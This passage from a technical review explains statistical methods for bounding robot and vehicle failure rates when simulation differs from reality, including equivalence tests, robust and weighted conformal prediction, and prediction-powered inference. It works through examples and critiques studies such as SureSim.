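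Lambertenghi and colleagues call it false confidence when a system passes in simulation but fails in reality, and a false alarm when the reverse happens. The real failure rate minus the simulated one equals the number of false-confidence cases minus false alarms, divided by the number of simulated-real pairs. They want new benchmarks to report both counts, and to separate routine cases from those near the line between pass and fail. Some disagreement will be due to chance, since a robot may pass and then fail on the same real trip. Repeating some real trials shows how much to expect.

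When nobody can rerun a simulated case in reality, existing recordings may contain a similar one. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) presents a search that takes a formal description of a traffic scene and returns the labelled recordings that fit it. Developers can then check whether a failure found in simulation also occurs on those recordings. Among 700 street images, five descriptions returned 58, 7, 2, 2 and 0 matches, and eight of the 58 were wrong because the labels put pedestrians in the wrong place. Kim and colleagues tested only the search, not whether simulated failures recurred. The main difficulty, as the small counts show, is that the rare scenes most worth simulating have few real counterparts.

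### Risk Estimation Fidelity

Zhao and colleagues turn the comparison of failure rates into a pass-or-fail test of the simulator, which they call Risk Estimation Fidelity. Let r̂ be the failure rate estimated from real runs and ŝ the rate estimated from simulated ones. The simulator passes, for a tolerance ε and a confidence of 1 − α, if

Pr(|ŝ − r̂| < ε) > 1 − α

With r and s as the true rates on the road and in the simulator, the difference splits into three parts:

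ŝ − r̂ = (ŝ − s) + (s − r) + (r − r̂)

The first and last parts are the sampling errors of the simulated and real runs, and the middle part is the simulator's bias.

In an invented example with 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, the estimated rates are 0.034 and 0.0225. They differ by 0.0115, and the tolerance is 0.02 at 95% confidence. The variance of the road estimate is 0.034 × 0.966 / 500, or 6.57 × 10⁻⁵, and that of the simulated estimate is 1.10 × 10⁻⁵. The standard error of the difference is the square root of their sum, 0.0088. Under a normal distribution with this standard error, centred on the observed difference, the probability of a difference within the tolerance is 0.83. The simulator fails because this is below 0.95.

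The road runs contribute 86% of the variance, so extra simulation hardly helps. When Zhao and colleagues double the simulated runs, the probability rises to 0.91, mostly because their second invented batch has a higher rate of near misses. With an unchanged rate, the probability would have reached only 0.84, or 0.85 with unlimited simulation. An improved simulator with 58 near misses in 2,000 runs passes, with a probability barely above 0.95.

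### The same example as an equivalence test

Risk Estimation Fidelity compares two estimates, but a safety claim is about the true rates, which an equivalence test addresses directly. The test starts from the assumption that the true rates differ by at least the tolerance, and the simulator passes only if there is enough evidence to reject that assumption. Testers compute a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check that all of it lies within the tolerance. If the tolerance is two percentage points, a simulator whose true gap is at least that large passes at most about 5% of the time.

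For the original simulator, the real rate minus the simulated rate is 1.15 percentage points, with an interval from −0.3 to 2.6. The simulator fails because the interval extends beyond 2. The improved simulator narrowly passes, with a difference of 0.5 percentage points and an interval from −0.97 to 1.97.

The more familiar test for a significant difference would be misleading here. The original gap of 1.15 points is only 1.3 standard errors, so the testers could truthfully report "no significant difference" for a simulator that fails the equivalence test. With fewer road runs, the simulator would be even more likely to show no significant difference, but less likely to pass the equivalence test.

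The improved simulator passed when tested against the same 500 road runs the testers had seen before changing it. If they keep adjusting it until it passes, the 5% error rate no longer holds. Lambertenghi and colleagues advise keeping evaluation data separate from the data used to tune a simulator, which here would mean testing against new road runs.

### What the measurement adds to the bound

Zhao and colleagues ran the improved simulator another 50,000 times and got an upper 95% confidence limit of 2.95% on its near-miss rate. Adding the tolerance of two percentage points gives an upper limit of 4.95% on the near-miss rate on the road.

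The 500 road runs alone give an exact 95% cap of 5.1%, slightly higher than the 4.95% cap that uses simulation. But the 4.95% cap combines two statements, each with up to a 5% chance of error, so its guaranteed confidence is only 90%. Simulation has no advantage at equal confidence, because the road runs alone give a 90% cap of 4.7%.

Improving the simulator did not lower the cap either. The data for the original simulator support a tolerance of 2.6 points, and adding that to its failure rate of 2.25% gives a cap of about 4.9%. The better simulator has a higher failure rate and a smaller tolerance, and these changes offset each other because both caps amount to the road estimate plus a margin for its sampling error. Paired trials can give a lower cap because real and simulated outcomes on the same case tend to be correlated, which cancels part of the sampling error.

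The same happens with prediction regions. The engineers who used 100 labelled real cases to measure a distance of 0.05 could guarantee only 71% coverage. If they had calibrated directly on those 100 cases, split conformal prediction would have given them at least 90% coverage on average. When there are enough labelled real cases to measure the gap, calibrating on them is usually better.

### Reusing a measured gap

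Measuring the gap is useful mainly when engineers can reuse the result. Suppose a new version of the driving software has a near-miss rate of 1% in 50,000 simulated runs. If the tolerance of two points still holds, the near-miss rate on the road is capped at about 3.1%, and engineers don't have to drive another 500 scenarios to find that cap. The cap can't fall below the tolerance, so even a version with no simulated near misses would get a cap of about 2%.

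But the original road runs used the old version, so they can't show that the tolerance holds for the new one. The gap depends on both the system and the simulator, so a certificate for the simulator alone means little. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that retraining the driving system, replacing a sensor model or modifying the vehicle can each change which discrepancies matter, and that a simulator update may improve the match in some conditions and worsen it in others. In Dolgov's satellite experiments, retraining the last stage of a network more than doubled the loss of coverage under harsh light.

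A short road test is unlikely to distinguish a near-miss rate of 3% from one of 5%. In 50 runs, a car would average 1.5 near misses at the lower rate and 2.5 at the higher.

Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore call for methods that identify which earlier evidence remains valid after a change and which claims need new paired measurements. They propose comparing targeted with full retesting after controlled changes, counting the real tests that targeted retesting saves and the wrong verdicts it misses. Until such results exist, engineers have to justify reusing earlier evidence after each change. The delivery company could reasonably keep using its measured gap after redesigning the customer app, but a new camera on the robot would require new paired trials.

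## Widen the bound to allow for the gap

Once engineers have an upper limit on the sim-to-real gap, they can widen a simulated bound enough to cover the gap. For a failure rate, they add the limit to the simulated rate. They can widen a prediction region in more ways, which differ mainly in what engineers must assume about the gap.

### Calibrate at a stricter level

Let d be an upper limit on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between simulated and real scores. A threshold that covers a share 1 − α′ of simulated cases covers at least 1 − α′ − d of real ones. Engineers who want coverage of 1 − α in the field can therefore set

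α′ = α − d

and calibrate as usual. For 90% coverage with d = 0.04, they calibrate at 94%. The only added assumption is that d really is an upper limit.

Once d reaches 0.1, no useful 90% bound is possible, because the engineers would have to cover 100% of simulated cases, and only a region that contains every possible answer is certain to do that. With 100 real cases, the general limit on the error of the measured curve is 0.136 at 95% confidence, so d exceeds 0.1 even if the simulated and real curves look identical. Engineers can use a one-sided version of the limit, since only a loss of coverage matters, but that is still 0.122. With the two-sided limit, bringing d below 0.1 takes 185 real cases if the measured distance is zero and about 740 if it is 0.05.

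Subtraction can also be far too strict, because it uses the largest gap anywhere along the curves. In the satellite experiment by Chenni and colleagues, it would have ruled out a 90% bound, even though the 95% threshold they set from renderings held on the photographs.

### Reweight the simulated cases

Suppose it rains on half of the delivery robot's simulated trips but on only 10% of its real ones. Weighted conformal prediction corrects the mix by giving each simulated case a weight:

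w(x) = frequency of input x in the field / frequency of x in simulation

Rainy trips get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and dry trips 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Engineers then add up weights instead of counting cases. The threshold is the smallest score q for which

(sum of w(xᵢ) over calibration cases with scores up to q) / (sum of all w(xᵢ) + w(x_new)) ≥ 1 − α

With equal weights, this is ordinary split conformal prediction. Unequal weights reduce precision somewhat, so 1,000 simulated trips, half of them rainy, give about as much precision as 610 equally weighted ones.

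The method extends the rank argument. Suppose we know all n + 1 cases but not which one is new. A lemma in *Kernel-based Optimally Weighted Conformal Time-Series Prediction* (2024), adapted from earlier work by Tibshirani and colleagues, gives the probability that a particular case is the new one. This probability is the joint density summed over the orderings that put that case last, divided by the joint density summed over all orderings. Each joint density multiplies the frequencies of the inputs by the probabilities of the outcomes given those inputs. If the outcome probabilities are the same in simulation and in the field, they cancel, and only the weights remain.

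So the method needs two conditions. First, the simulator must produce every kind of input that occurs in the field. If it never generates snow, reweighting can't add it. Second, for a given input, each outcome must be as likely in simulation as in the field. Rendering and sensor errors break this condition. If simulated rain never wets the camera lens, the robot will make too few errors on simulated rainy trips. Reweighting corrects the proportion of rainy trips but not the error rate on them.

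Changing the definition of the input doesn't solve this. If the input is a short description such as "rain, dusk", simulated and real inputs overlap, but the errors for a given description may differ. If the input is the full camera image, the overlap largely disappears because renderings differ detectably from photographs. Reweighting is therefore best for correcting a test programme that ran some conditions too often, such as one that held half its runs at icy junctions.

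Engineers can also fix the weights in advance, giving less to cases they trust less. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) writes out the guarantee, which comes from *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ dᵢ

Here w̃ᵢ is case i's share of the total weight, with the new case counted at weight 1, and dᵢ is the total variation distance between the dataset and the same dataset with case i and the new case swapped. When all the calibration cases are independent draws from one simulator, every dᵢ is the same, so favouring some cases over others gains nothing. Fixed weights are more useful when the cases come from several simulators of different quality.

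### Cover every distribution within a chosen distance

Robust conformal prediction sets a threshold that works for every field distribution within a chosen distance (the radius) of the simulated one. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use this method in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* to predict, while a machine is running, whether it will break a safety rule.

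For a threshold that covers a share β of simulated scores, let g(β) be the lowest coverage it could have under any distribution within the radius. Engineers raise β until g(β) reaches 1 − α, with a small correction for the number of calibration cases. If they measure distance by total variation, with radius ε, then

g(β) = max(0, β − ε)

so the method reduces to subtracting the gap.

In one example, a simulated F-16 must stay at or above 60 feet. With 2,000 calibration flights and a target of 80%, using a radius of 0.142 raises the threshold from the 1,601st smallest score to the 1,885th. Across 50 repetitions, only this higher, robust threshold met the target. But the "deployed" flights were the same simulated trajectory with slightly more noise (a standard deviation of 3.5 feet instead of 3), so the example shows that the formula works when the radius is right but is little evidence about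 real aircraft.

The choice of distance is an assumption. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the two distributions through ratios of probabilities, allows a 90% bound at any finite radius. At a radius of 0.1, covering about 98.4% of simulated scores is enough. But the divergence is finite only if every range of scores that occurs in the field also has some probability in simulation. This condition could easily fail if a robot hits glass doors in the field and its simulator has none.

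Other distances limit how far the scores themselves can move. If each real score is at most r larger than a matching simulated one, engineers can add r to the threshold. With r = 3 centimetres, a region of plus or minus 14 centimetres becomes plus or minus 17. The Lévy–Prokhorov distance also allows a share ρ of the scores to change by any amount. The threshold is then the 1 − α + ρ quantile of the simulated scores, plus r.

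The radius in a margin formula has to come from outside the formula. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, say that nobody can know it without prior knowledge. They suggest treating it as a tunable parameter or estimating it from a few field trajectories. For generated data, they also derive a limit from the generative model's error on held-out field data. When a new condition has no data, they borrow data from the most similar known conditions.

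If engineers estimate the radius from field data, they have to allow for sampling error in the estimate. If they choose it by judgement, they can claim only "90% coverage, provided that the gap is at most r." This can be useful, but quoting it as plain 90% coverage would hide the assumption about the gap.

Rahaman and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated vehicle that had to pass two moving obstacles in a two-lane corridor. A generative model produced calibration scores to match current conditions, which they summarised as the obstacles' average sideways speed. They used ten test environments, five of which had also provided training data for the model.

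When the vehicle planned its whole route at the start, generated scores without a margin led to safety violations. With a margin, the regions kept their 90% coverage and the vehicle was almost perfectly safe in all ten environments. When it replanned at every step, there were fewer collisions even where coverage was poor. Replanning can compensate for bad prediction regions, so a lack of collisions is weak evidence that the regions have their stated coverage. The test environments were also simulated, so the experiment doesn't show that the margin would be large enough on a road.

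Sometimes the required margin is so wide that the bound becomes useless. For example, the cone for Dolgov's retrained satellite network would have to include most orientations to regain 90% coverage under harsh light.

### Bound the error in the dynamics

Engineers can also design a controller that tolerates the gap. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) defines a function γ(x, u) that bounds how much two models' predictions of the next state can differ, given the current state x and the control input u.

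One model is a simple set of equations, and the other is a detailed simulator that the researchers assume is close to reality. Despite the title, they leave measurements on real systems to future work. The function also limits only the error in the simulator's average next state, so individual runs can deviate further.

To build the function, they choose sample states such that every possible state lies within a distance ε of one. At each sample state, and for each control input, they run the equations once and the simulator many times. They then fit a function h(x, u) that lies above all the observed differences, with an allowance for sampling error. The final limit is

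γ(x, u) = h(x, u) + Lε + δ

Lε covers the states between samples. L is the sum of three Lipschitz constants, which are the fastest rates at which the equations, the simulator's average and the fitted function can change with the state. δ adds an allowance for sampling error. The controller treats the gap as a disturbance of up to γ and must work despite it.

This approach requires smooth dynamics. When a wheel hits a kerb, a tiny change in position can change the next state abruptly, so L may be very large or infinite. The researchers estimate L from data, so they could miss an abrupt change that falls between sampled states.

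The main case study uses a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in the Gazebo simulator. With a controller based on an earlier gap function, which ignored the simulator's randomness, the robot collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from one starting position. With the new controller, it collided in none of 1,000. This gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.3% on the collision rate for that starting position in that simulator.

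The formal guarantee is less convincing. It gives 95.95% confidence that the average trajectory reaches the target without a collision. But the published margin γ for the robot's position is about 0.112 per time step, while the robot can move at most 0.01. No controller could keep the robot on course against a disturbance as large as that margin.

Sangeerth and colleagues report 8.7 hours of data collection, which is also hard to reconcile with their stated sampling plan. At their value of ε, covering the robot's states takes at least 4.9 million samples. Testing each sample with 441 control inputs, 1,000 times per input, would take more than two trillion one-step runs. The collision counts are therefore better evidence for the controller than the 95.95% figure. The number of runs also suggests how hard it would be to replace the simulator with a real robot.

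*Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) warns that a badly chosen form for the fitted function can make the limit overly conservative. In the TurtleBot study, the position limit varied by less than 2% across control inputs and hardly at all with the state, so it was effectively a constant margin for the whole room.

### Learn the margin from past scenarios

A company that has run its robot in many towns knows roughly how wrong its simulator was in each. Iyengar, Lin and Wang (2025), in *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves*, use such errors to set a margin for the next town. They call each setting a scenario, which could be a town, a survey question or a set of operating conditions.

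The simulator's error in a scenario is the gap between a real population quantity, such as the robot's true failure rate in a town, and the simulator's estimate of it. The goal is a curve V(τ) such that the error in a new scenario is at most V(τ) with probability τ. Nobody observes the true failure rate in any town, only the outcomes of a limited number of trips, so the procedure also allows for the uncertainty in estimating that rate.

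1. For each past scenario, compute a confidence interval for the real quantity, with confidence γ.
2. Find the value in that interval that is furthest from the simulator's estimate, and record the distance as the worst-case error.
3. Sort the worst-case errors from all the scenarios.
4. To get V(τ), read the sorted list at level γτ + (1 − γ), using the average γ if it varies between scenarios.

The last step is needed because some of the intervals miss the truth. Among the 10% of scenarios with the largest true errors, the worst-case error is at least as large as the true error in a share γ of them, on average. So at least 0.1γ of all the worst-case errors reach the 90th percentile of the true errors. The bound is therefore read from the list of worst-case errors at 1 − 0.1γ, which is 91.3% instead of 90% when γ = 0.87.

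If V(0.9) were two percentage points, the company could add two points to the simulated failure rate in a new town before making any real trips there. The resulting cap would hold in about nine new towns out of ten, provided the new towns resemble a random draw from the same population as the old ones and the simulator and its settings stay the same. A company that has operated in only one town has no curve to use.

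Iyengar and colleagues applied the method to language models that simulate survey respondents. They used 235 questions from the World Values Survey, with about 450 to 500 human answers and 200 simulated ones for each question. They scaled the answers from −1 to 1 and measured error as the squared difference between the average human answer and the average simulated one. Of four models, GPT-4o had the lowest curve throughout. All four did better than random answering on more than 80% of the questions, but each had a tail of questions with large errors, which an average would have hidden. On a separate set of 412 mathematics questions for school students, several models were no better than random guessing at matching how often students answered correctly.

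The margins include an allowance for limited human data. Even a simulator that matched the observed average exactly would get a worst-case error of about 0.11 with 500 answers to a question, and about 0.28 with 50, on the scale from −1 to 1. The researchers tested the curve using the full pool of up to 96,220 respondents as a stand-in for the truth. It was very conservative at 50 answers per question and much tighter from 500 upwards.

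The guarantee also depends on the number of scenarios. The plotted curves use a version that holds as that number grows without limit. The version for a finite number subtracts a further correction, about 10.5 percentage points for 235 questions at 95% confidence. Even a bound set at the largest worst-case error in the list is then guaranteed to hold for only about 89% of new questions. A company with records from 20 towns would get a much weaker guarantee.

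### Make the guarantee conditional on a valid model

Engineers can instead keep the bound as it is and state how confident they are that the model behind it still applies. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) does this for systems that steer by camera.

The method divides the possible states into tiles and records how often the vision system makes errors of each size in each tile. It then replaces each frequency with a confidence interval. A model checker, a program that examines every behaviour a model allows, finds the lowest chance of success, 1 − β, for any error frequencies within those intervals.

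For a new environment, they collect fresh runs and calculate, for each tile, the probability that the new error frequencies lie within the old intervals. This is a Bayesian posterior probability, obtained by updating a uniform prior with the new data. They avoid a significance test because it would give only a yes-or-no answer on whether the environments differ. The median probability over all tiles is the validity, 1 − γ. This γ is unrelated to the simulation-gap function or the survey intervals. They conclude that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system succeeds in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β.

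Engineers can widen the intervals to make them more likely to include the new environment, but the model checker's analysis then covers worse cases, so the guaranteed chance of success falls.

In the main experiment, a simulated agent steered towards a waypoint using noisy estimates of its location. Four datasets from the original environment had validities between 0.65 and 0.78. Ten datasets from shifted environments all had a validity of zero, and the agent's success rate in them ranged from about 50% down to 2.5%. Validity separated these two groups perfectly, but the researchers had left out all the smaller shifts, for which an early warning would be most useful, because they couldn't tell whether those environments were inside the model.

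Using the median is another weakness, because up to half the tiles can have a lower validity than the reported one, and a single bad tile next to a barrier may be enough to cause a crash. The formal theorem covers the most conservative choice, the lowest validity over all tiles. Peper and colleagues did not use that minimum in their experiments because tiles with little data make it very low.

The new runs alone can also support a stronger claim. In the original environment, the model checker guaranteed a success rate of at least 58%. The agent succeeded in every validation run, which gives a lower limit of 99.5% at 99% confidence without any model. The conditional guarantee is more useful when engineers can record the vision system's errors in a new place but can't yet risk complete missions there.

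### What each method requires

If engineers can match real cases with simulated ones, correcting the simulated average with paired trials often gives a tighter bound than adding a margin. The table is for those who still need one of the methods above.

| Method | Real data needed | Assumption added | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter calibration level | Several hundred labelled cases for a 90% bound | The limit d on the distance holds | α − d is zero or negative |
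| Weighted calibration | Field inputs, without labels | Inputs overlap, and outcomes given the input are the same | A few cases carry most of the weight, or errors differ on matched inputs |
| Robust calibration | None if engineers choose the radius, labelled cases if they measure it | The field distribution lies within the radius | Coverage on real cases falls short, or the region is too wide to use |
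| Simulation-gap function | Repeated one-step runs across the whole range of states | Smooth dynamics and dense enough samples | Observed differences exceed γ, or no controller can tolerate it |
| Quantile curve | Real results from many past scenarios | The new scenario comes from the same population | Errors in new scenarios exceed the curve more often than stated |
| Guarantee conditional on validity | Runs in the new environment with known true states | The model's intervals contain the new error frequencies | Validity is low overall or in tiles that matter for safety |

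## Correct a simulated average with paired real trials

A margin has to cover the largest gap between simulation and reality that the data allow. Engineers with paired trials can instead estimate the gap and correct for it, using prediction-powered inference (PPI). Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed PPI in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientists with many machine-learning predictions and few measurements. A simulated outcome is also a prediction of a real one, so the same formula works for a simulator.

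### The estimate

PPI takes three steps.

1. Simulate many cases and average the outcomes.
2. In each paired trial, subtract the simulated outcome from the real one. The average of these differences is the rectifier.
3. Add the rectifier to the simulated average.

With f for a simulated outcome, Y for a real one, N simulation-only cases and n pairs, this is

estimate = (1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (Y − f)

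where the first sum runs over the simulation-only cases and the second over the pairs.

Suppose the delivery company's 100 paired trips turn out like this:

| | Fails in simulation | Succeeds in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on the street | 7 | 5 |
| Succeeds on the street | 2 | 86 |

The robot fails on 12 real trips and 9 simulated ones, so the rectifier is (12 − 9)/100 = 0.03. It fails in 8% of the 10,000 further simulations. The estimated real failure rate is therefore 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.11, or 11%.

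The simulator's bias cancels out of this sum. Let r be the true failure rate on the street and s the rate in the simulator. Over many repetitions of the whole exercise, the simulated average has mean s and the rectifier has mean r − s, so their sum has mean r, whatever s is. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the same argument in *No Free Lunch*, and it doesn't depend on any property of the predictions.

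The estimate is right on average even if the simulator is useless. If the true failure rate is 12% and the simulator decides each trip by tossing a coin, the simulated average will be about 0.5 and the rectifier will be about −0.38, which corrects the estimate to about 0.12. If the robot never fails in the simulator, the simulated average is zero and the rectifier equals the failure rate in the real trials, so the company gets the same estimate as it would from the real trials alone.

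*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the formula is identical to an estimator that survey statisticians published in 1976, long before it got its current name. Angelopoulos and colleagues also acknowledge the connection. Survey statisticians had the same problem, because they could easily collect an imperfect figure for everyone, but the correct figure was harder to collect and they had it for only a few people.

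### How much the simulations are worth

Being right on average is not enough, because a single estimate can still be far off. Its standard error is

√( variance of (Y − f) / n + variance of f / N )

For outcomes of 0 or 1, the variance of Y − f is the share of pairs that disagree, minus the square of the rectifier. The robot's outcomes disagree on 7 trips in 100, so the variance is 0.07 − 0.0009 = 0.0691. The simulated outcomes have a variance of 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736. The standard error is then

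√(0.0691/100 + 0.0736/10,000) ≈ 0.026

The 100 real trips alone give an estimate of 12% with a standard error of √(0.12 × 0.88/100) ≈ 0.032. The company would need about 150 real trips to reduce the standard error to 0.026, so adding the simulations reduces it about as much as 50 more real trips would.

The simulation-only trips contribute only about 1% of the variance, so nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 pairs.

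The gain in precision depends on the same trips failing in both columns. If the robot had again failed on 12 real and 9 simulated trips, but never on the same trip, the estimate would still be 11%. The pairs would then disagree on 21 trips, and the standard error would be 0.046, which is larger than with the real trips alone. With a failure rate of 12%, simulation improves precision only if the outcomes disagree on fewer than about 11% of trips. The coin-tossing simulator is far over that limit, and using it with 100 real trips would give an estimate only as precise as one from about 30 real trips alone.

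A good predictor can greatly reduce the number of real measurements needed. In one example from Angelopoulos and colleagues, a computer-vision model classified images of galaxies that volunteers had also labelled. Establishing that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 human labels with the model's predictions and 449 without them. In an analysis of income and health insurance, the reduction was much smaller, from 6,653 labels to 5,569. When Angelopoulos and colleagues treated the predictions as measurements, which corresponds to relying on simulation alone, the resulting interval missed the true value in every application.

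### Why small samples need a different interval

Engineers usually turn a standard error into a bound with the normal approximation, which treats the estimate as if it followed a bell curve. For an upper bound with 95% confidence, they add 1.645 standard errors to the estimate. The robot's failure rate would then be at most 11% + 1.645 × 2.64%, or about 15.3%.

This bound can fail badly with few pairs. Suppose that on one trip in 80, a robot succeeds in simulation but fails on the street, and that the outcomes otherwise agree. A sample of 30 pairs has a 69% chance of containing no disagreement. The estimated variance of the rectifier is then zero, so its interval has zero width and misses the true rectifier of 1.25 percentage points.

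Abraham (2026), in *Exact, narrow and fast*, calculated how often this happens for a variable with three equally spaced values, such as a rectifier whose differences are each −1, 0 or 1. Over a grid of possible distributions, the worst coverage of the nominal 95% normal interval was 31% with 30 observations and 12% with 10. A finer grid would have included rarer disagreements and given lower figures. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also argues against the normal approximation when language models are tested on fewer than a few hundred data points.

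Running more simulations doesn't solve this problem, because it comes from having too few pairs. *Covariance-Calibrated Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a linear regression example in which the normal interval contains the true value less often than it should, and adding unlabelled data, the counterpart of extra simulations, doesn't fix this.

Finite-sample intervals keep their stated coverage at every sample size. Abraham recommends one that Norbert Gaffke proposed in 2005 and two other researchers proved valid in 2026. To get an upper limit on the rectifier, the company adds one imaginary pair with the worst possible result, a street failure that the simulator missed. It then gives all 101 pairs random weights that add to 1 and computes the distribution of the weighted average. The limit is a high percentile of that distribution. In Abraham's comparison for 30 or fewer observations,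 this was the shortest interval that kept its coverage, 17–20% shorter than a widely used alternative based on betting strategies.

The company also needs an upper limit on the simulated failure rate, and it has to divide its 5% allowance for error between the two limits. If it gives 4.5% to the rectifier and 0.5% to the simulations, the limits are about 8.9 and 8.7 percentage points. Adding them shows that the real failure rate is at most about 17.6%, with at least 95% confidence.

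The fair comparison is with the exact binomial bound from the real trips alone, which is about 18.7%. Simulation lowers the bound by one point, but nearly all of this comes from the estimate, which happens to be 11% instead of 12%. The margin above the estimate is 6.6 points with simulation and 6.7 without, so the bound reflects almost none of the 50-trip gain implied by the standard errors.

Part of the loss comes from splitting the allowance, and more simulations reduce that part. With a million simulations and the same 8% failure rate, the margin would shrink to about 5.9 points. The rest of the loss comes from requiring a guarantee that holds for 100 pairs. A company that plans to quote a finite-sample bound should also use finite-sample intervals to judge whether the simulations are worth running. If failures are much rarer than 12%, these intervals are too wide to be useful, and the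 company needs methods designed for rare events.

### What PPI assumes

The paired and simulation-only cases must come from the same field distribution. The first part of the estimate describes the simulation-only cases and the second the pairs, so the bias cancels only if the two groups are alike. Mozer warns that the large pool is often a convenience sample and may not represent the same population as the labelled cases.

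The company must choose the trips for its real trials at random. Suppose half its orders go along quiet streets, where the simulator understates the failure rate by one percentage point, and half along busy streets, where it understates the rate by five. The rectifier should then be three points. If the staff drive only on quiet streets because it is easier, the rectifier will be about one point and the estimated failure rate about two points too low, however many trips they drive.

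If the company knows how the pairs it chose differ from the field, it can correct part of this problem by reweighting them. Angelopoulos and colleagues do this in much the same way that weighted conformal prediction reweights simulated cases. Reweighting can't account for busy streets if the staff never drove on one.

Random selection can also replace the assumption that orders are independent draws from a wider population. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a version for a fixed list of cases. Here the list would be the 10,100 orders, and the only randomness would be in which 100 the company drives. The company then knows the simulated failure rate over the whole list exactly, so it can use the full error allowance for the rectifier. The bound applies only to those 10,100 orders, not to next year's.

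Engineers must fix the method for turning a real case into a simulated one before the real results come in. If they adjust the simulator's friction until it reproduces the 100 real outcomes, simulation and reality will agree more closely on those trips than on new ones, and the interval will be too short. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) measured this effect by fitting a prediction rule to the same labelled data that supplied the correction. Nominal 95% intervals covered the truth only about 58% of the time when a tenth of the data had labels, and 84% of the time when a fifth did.

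The standard remedy is cross-fitting, in which engineers tune the simulator on one part of the pairs, compute the rectifier on the other, and then swap the parts. In the same experiment, cross-fitting brought coverage close to 95% once a fifth of the data had labels. Driving a new random set of trips after tuning is simpler, if the company can afford it.

Finite-sample intervals also need an outcome with known limits, such as failure recorded as 0 or 1. Repair cost may have no known upper limit, in which case one extremely expensive accident missing from the pairs could change the average by any amount.

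PPI therefore still needs a representative sample of cases, even though it does not need an accurate simulator. If the company's list of expected orders leaves out a hilly estate where the robot tips over, the pairs leave it out too, and the correction cannot account for those failures.

The correction also applies only to the average. Mozer shows that using one pooled rectifier to compare two groups can bias the estimated difference between them. Suppose the simulator understates the failure rate of the robot's old software by one percentage point and that of its new software by five. Adding the same correction to both leaves the difference wrong by four points, and collecting more pairs doesn't reduce that error. Each version needs its own rectifier, and so does each district if the company wants to state separate bounds for them.

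### SureSim, a test on a robot arm

Badithela and colleagues applied PPI, in a framework they call SureSim, to a robot arm that picks up an object and puts it in a box or on a plate. Each attempt got a score from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp. The two controllers they tested were a diffusion policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate and π0, a general-purpose robot model that they had fine-tuned on seven objects.

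They collected about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. For each analysis, they drew 60 objects at random as the paired set and added simulations of up to 2,100 other objects. They repeated the draw 100 times and computed 90% intervals with the betting method. To measure the gain from simulation, they calculated how many real trials alone would have given an equally narrow interval.

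| Controller | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.72 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

The variances alone would suggest larger savings, with the first two controllers needing about 48% and 35% fewer real trials if simulation were unlimited. As in the delivery example, requiring a guarantee that holds for small samples removes much of the benefit.

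The two π0 results come from the same controller and simulator, and differ only in whether the test included a fourth starting position for the object, which was harder both in reality and in simulation. With just the three easy positions, the robot's average real score was 0.98, so scores varied too little for the simulator to predict much. With the fourth position included, the simulator could predict which attempts would score badly. A correlation measured on one mix of cases is therefore a poor guide to how many real trials the simulator would save on another.

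Badithela and colleagues took two steps to make the scores in each pair agree better. They used the same random seed in both trials, since the diffusion policy's actions are partly random. They also replaced each simulated score with an average over 20 runs from slightly different starting positions, all within a square two centimetres wide. PPI allows this because the average is still a prediction of the real score. Averaging removes some of the simulator's noise without using any real trials.

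The theorem that guarantees the intervals' coverage assumes that all the objects, paired or not, are independent draws from one distribution. The experiment met this assumption only approximately. Badithela and colleagues had no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models, so they took the additional simulated objects from RoboCASA, a separate repository. They removed objects whose category or shape had no counterpart in the real set, which helps but doesn't make the two sets a sample from one population.

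In the four-position test of π0, the average simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the RoboCASA ones. The average real score on the paired objects was 0.825, so the rectifier was 0.005. Adding it to 0.772 gives 0.777, nearly five percentage points below the real average. These figures are averages over 100 draws, so an unlucky selection of 60 objects probably doesn't explain the difference.

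If the 120 physical objects represent the field, as Badithela and colleagues assume, PPI has introduced an error that the real trials alone would not have had. The RoboCASA objects might resemble the field more closely, but then the rectifier would come from the wrong objects. The interval's width doesn't reveal either problem. For the diffusion policy, the two simulated averages were only 0.014 apart. Anyone using PPI should compare the two averages before computing a bound, since doing so takes almost no effort.

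The true average over all possible objects is unknown, so the researchers checked coverage by treating one simulator setting as "reality" and another as the simulation, and by generating artificial scores with a known average. On the artificial scores, SureSim's intervals always reached their stated coverage. A competing method that relied on an estimated variance fell short in some tests as simulated data increased. These checks support the mathematics of the intervals but don't test the choice of objects.

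### A protocol built on scanned scenes

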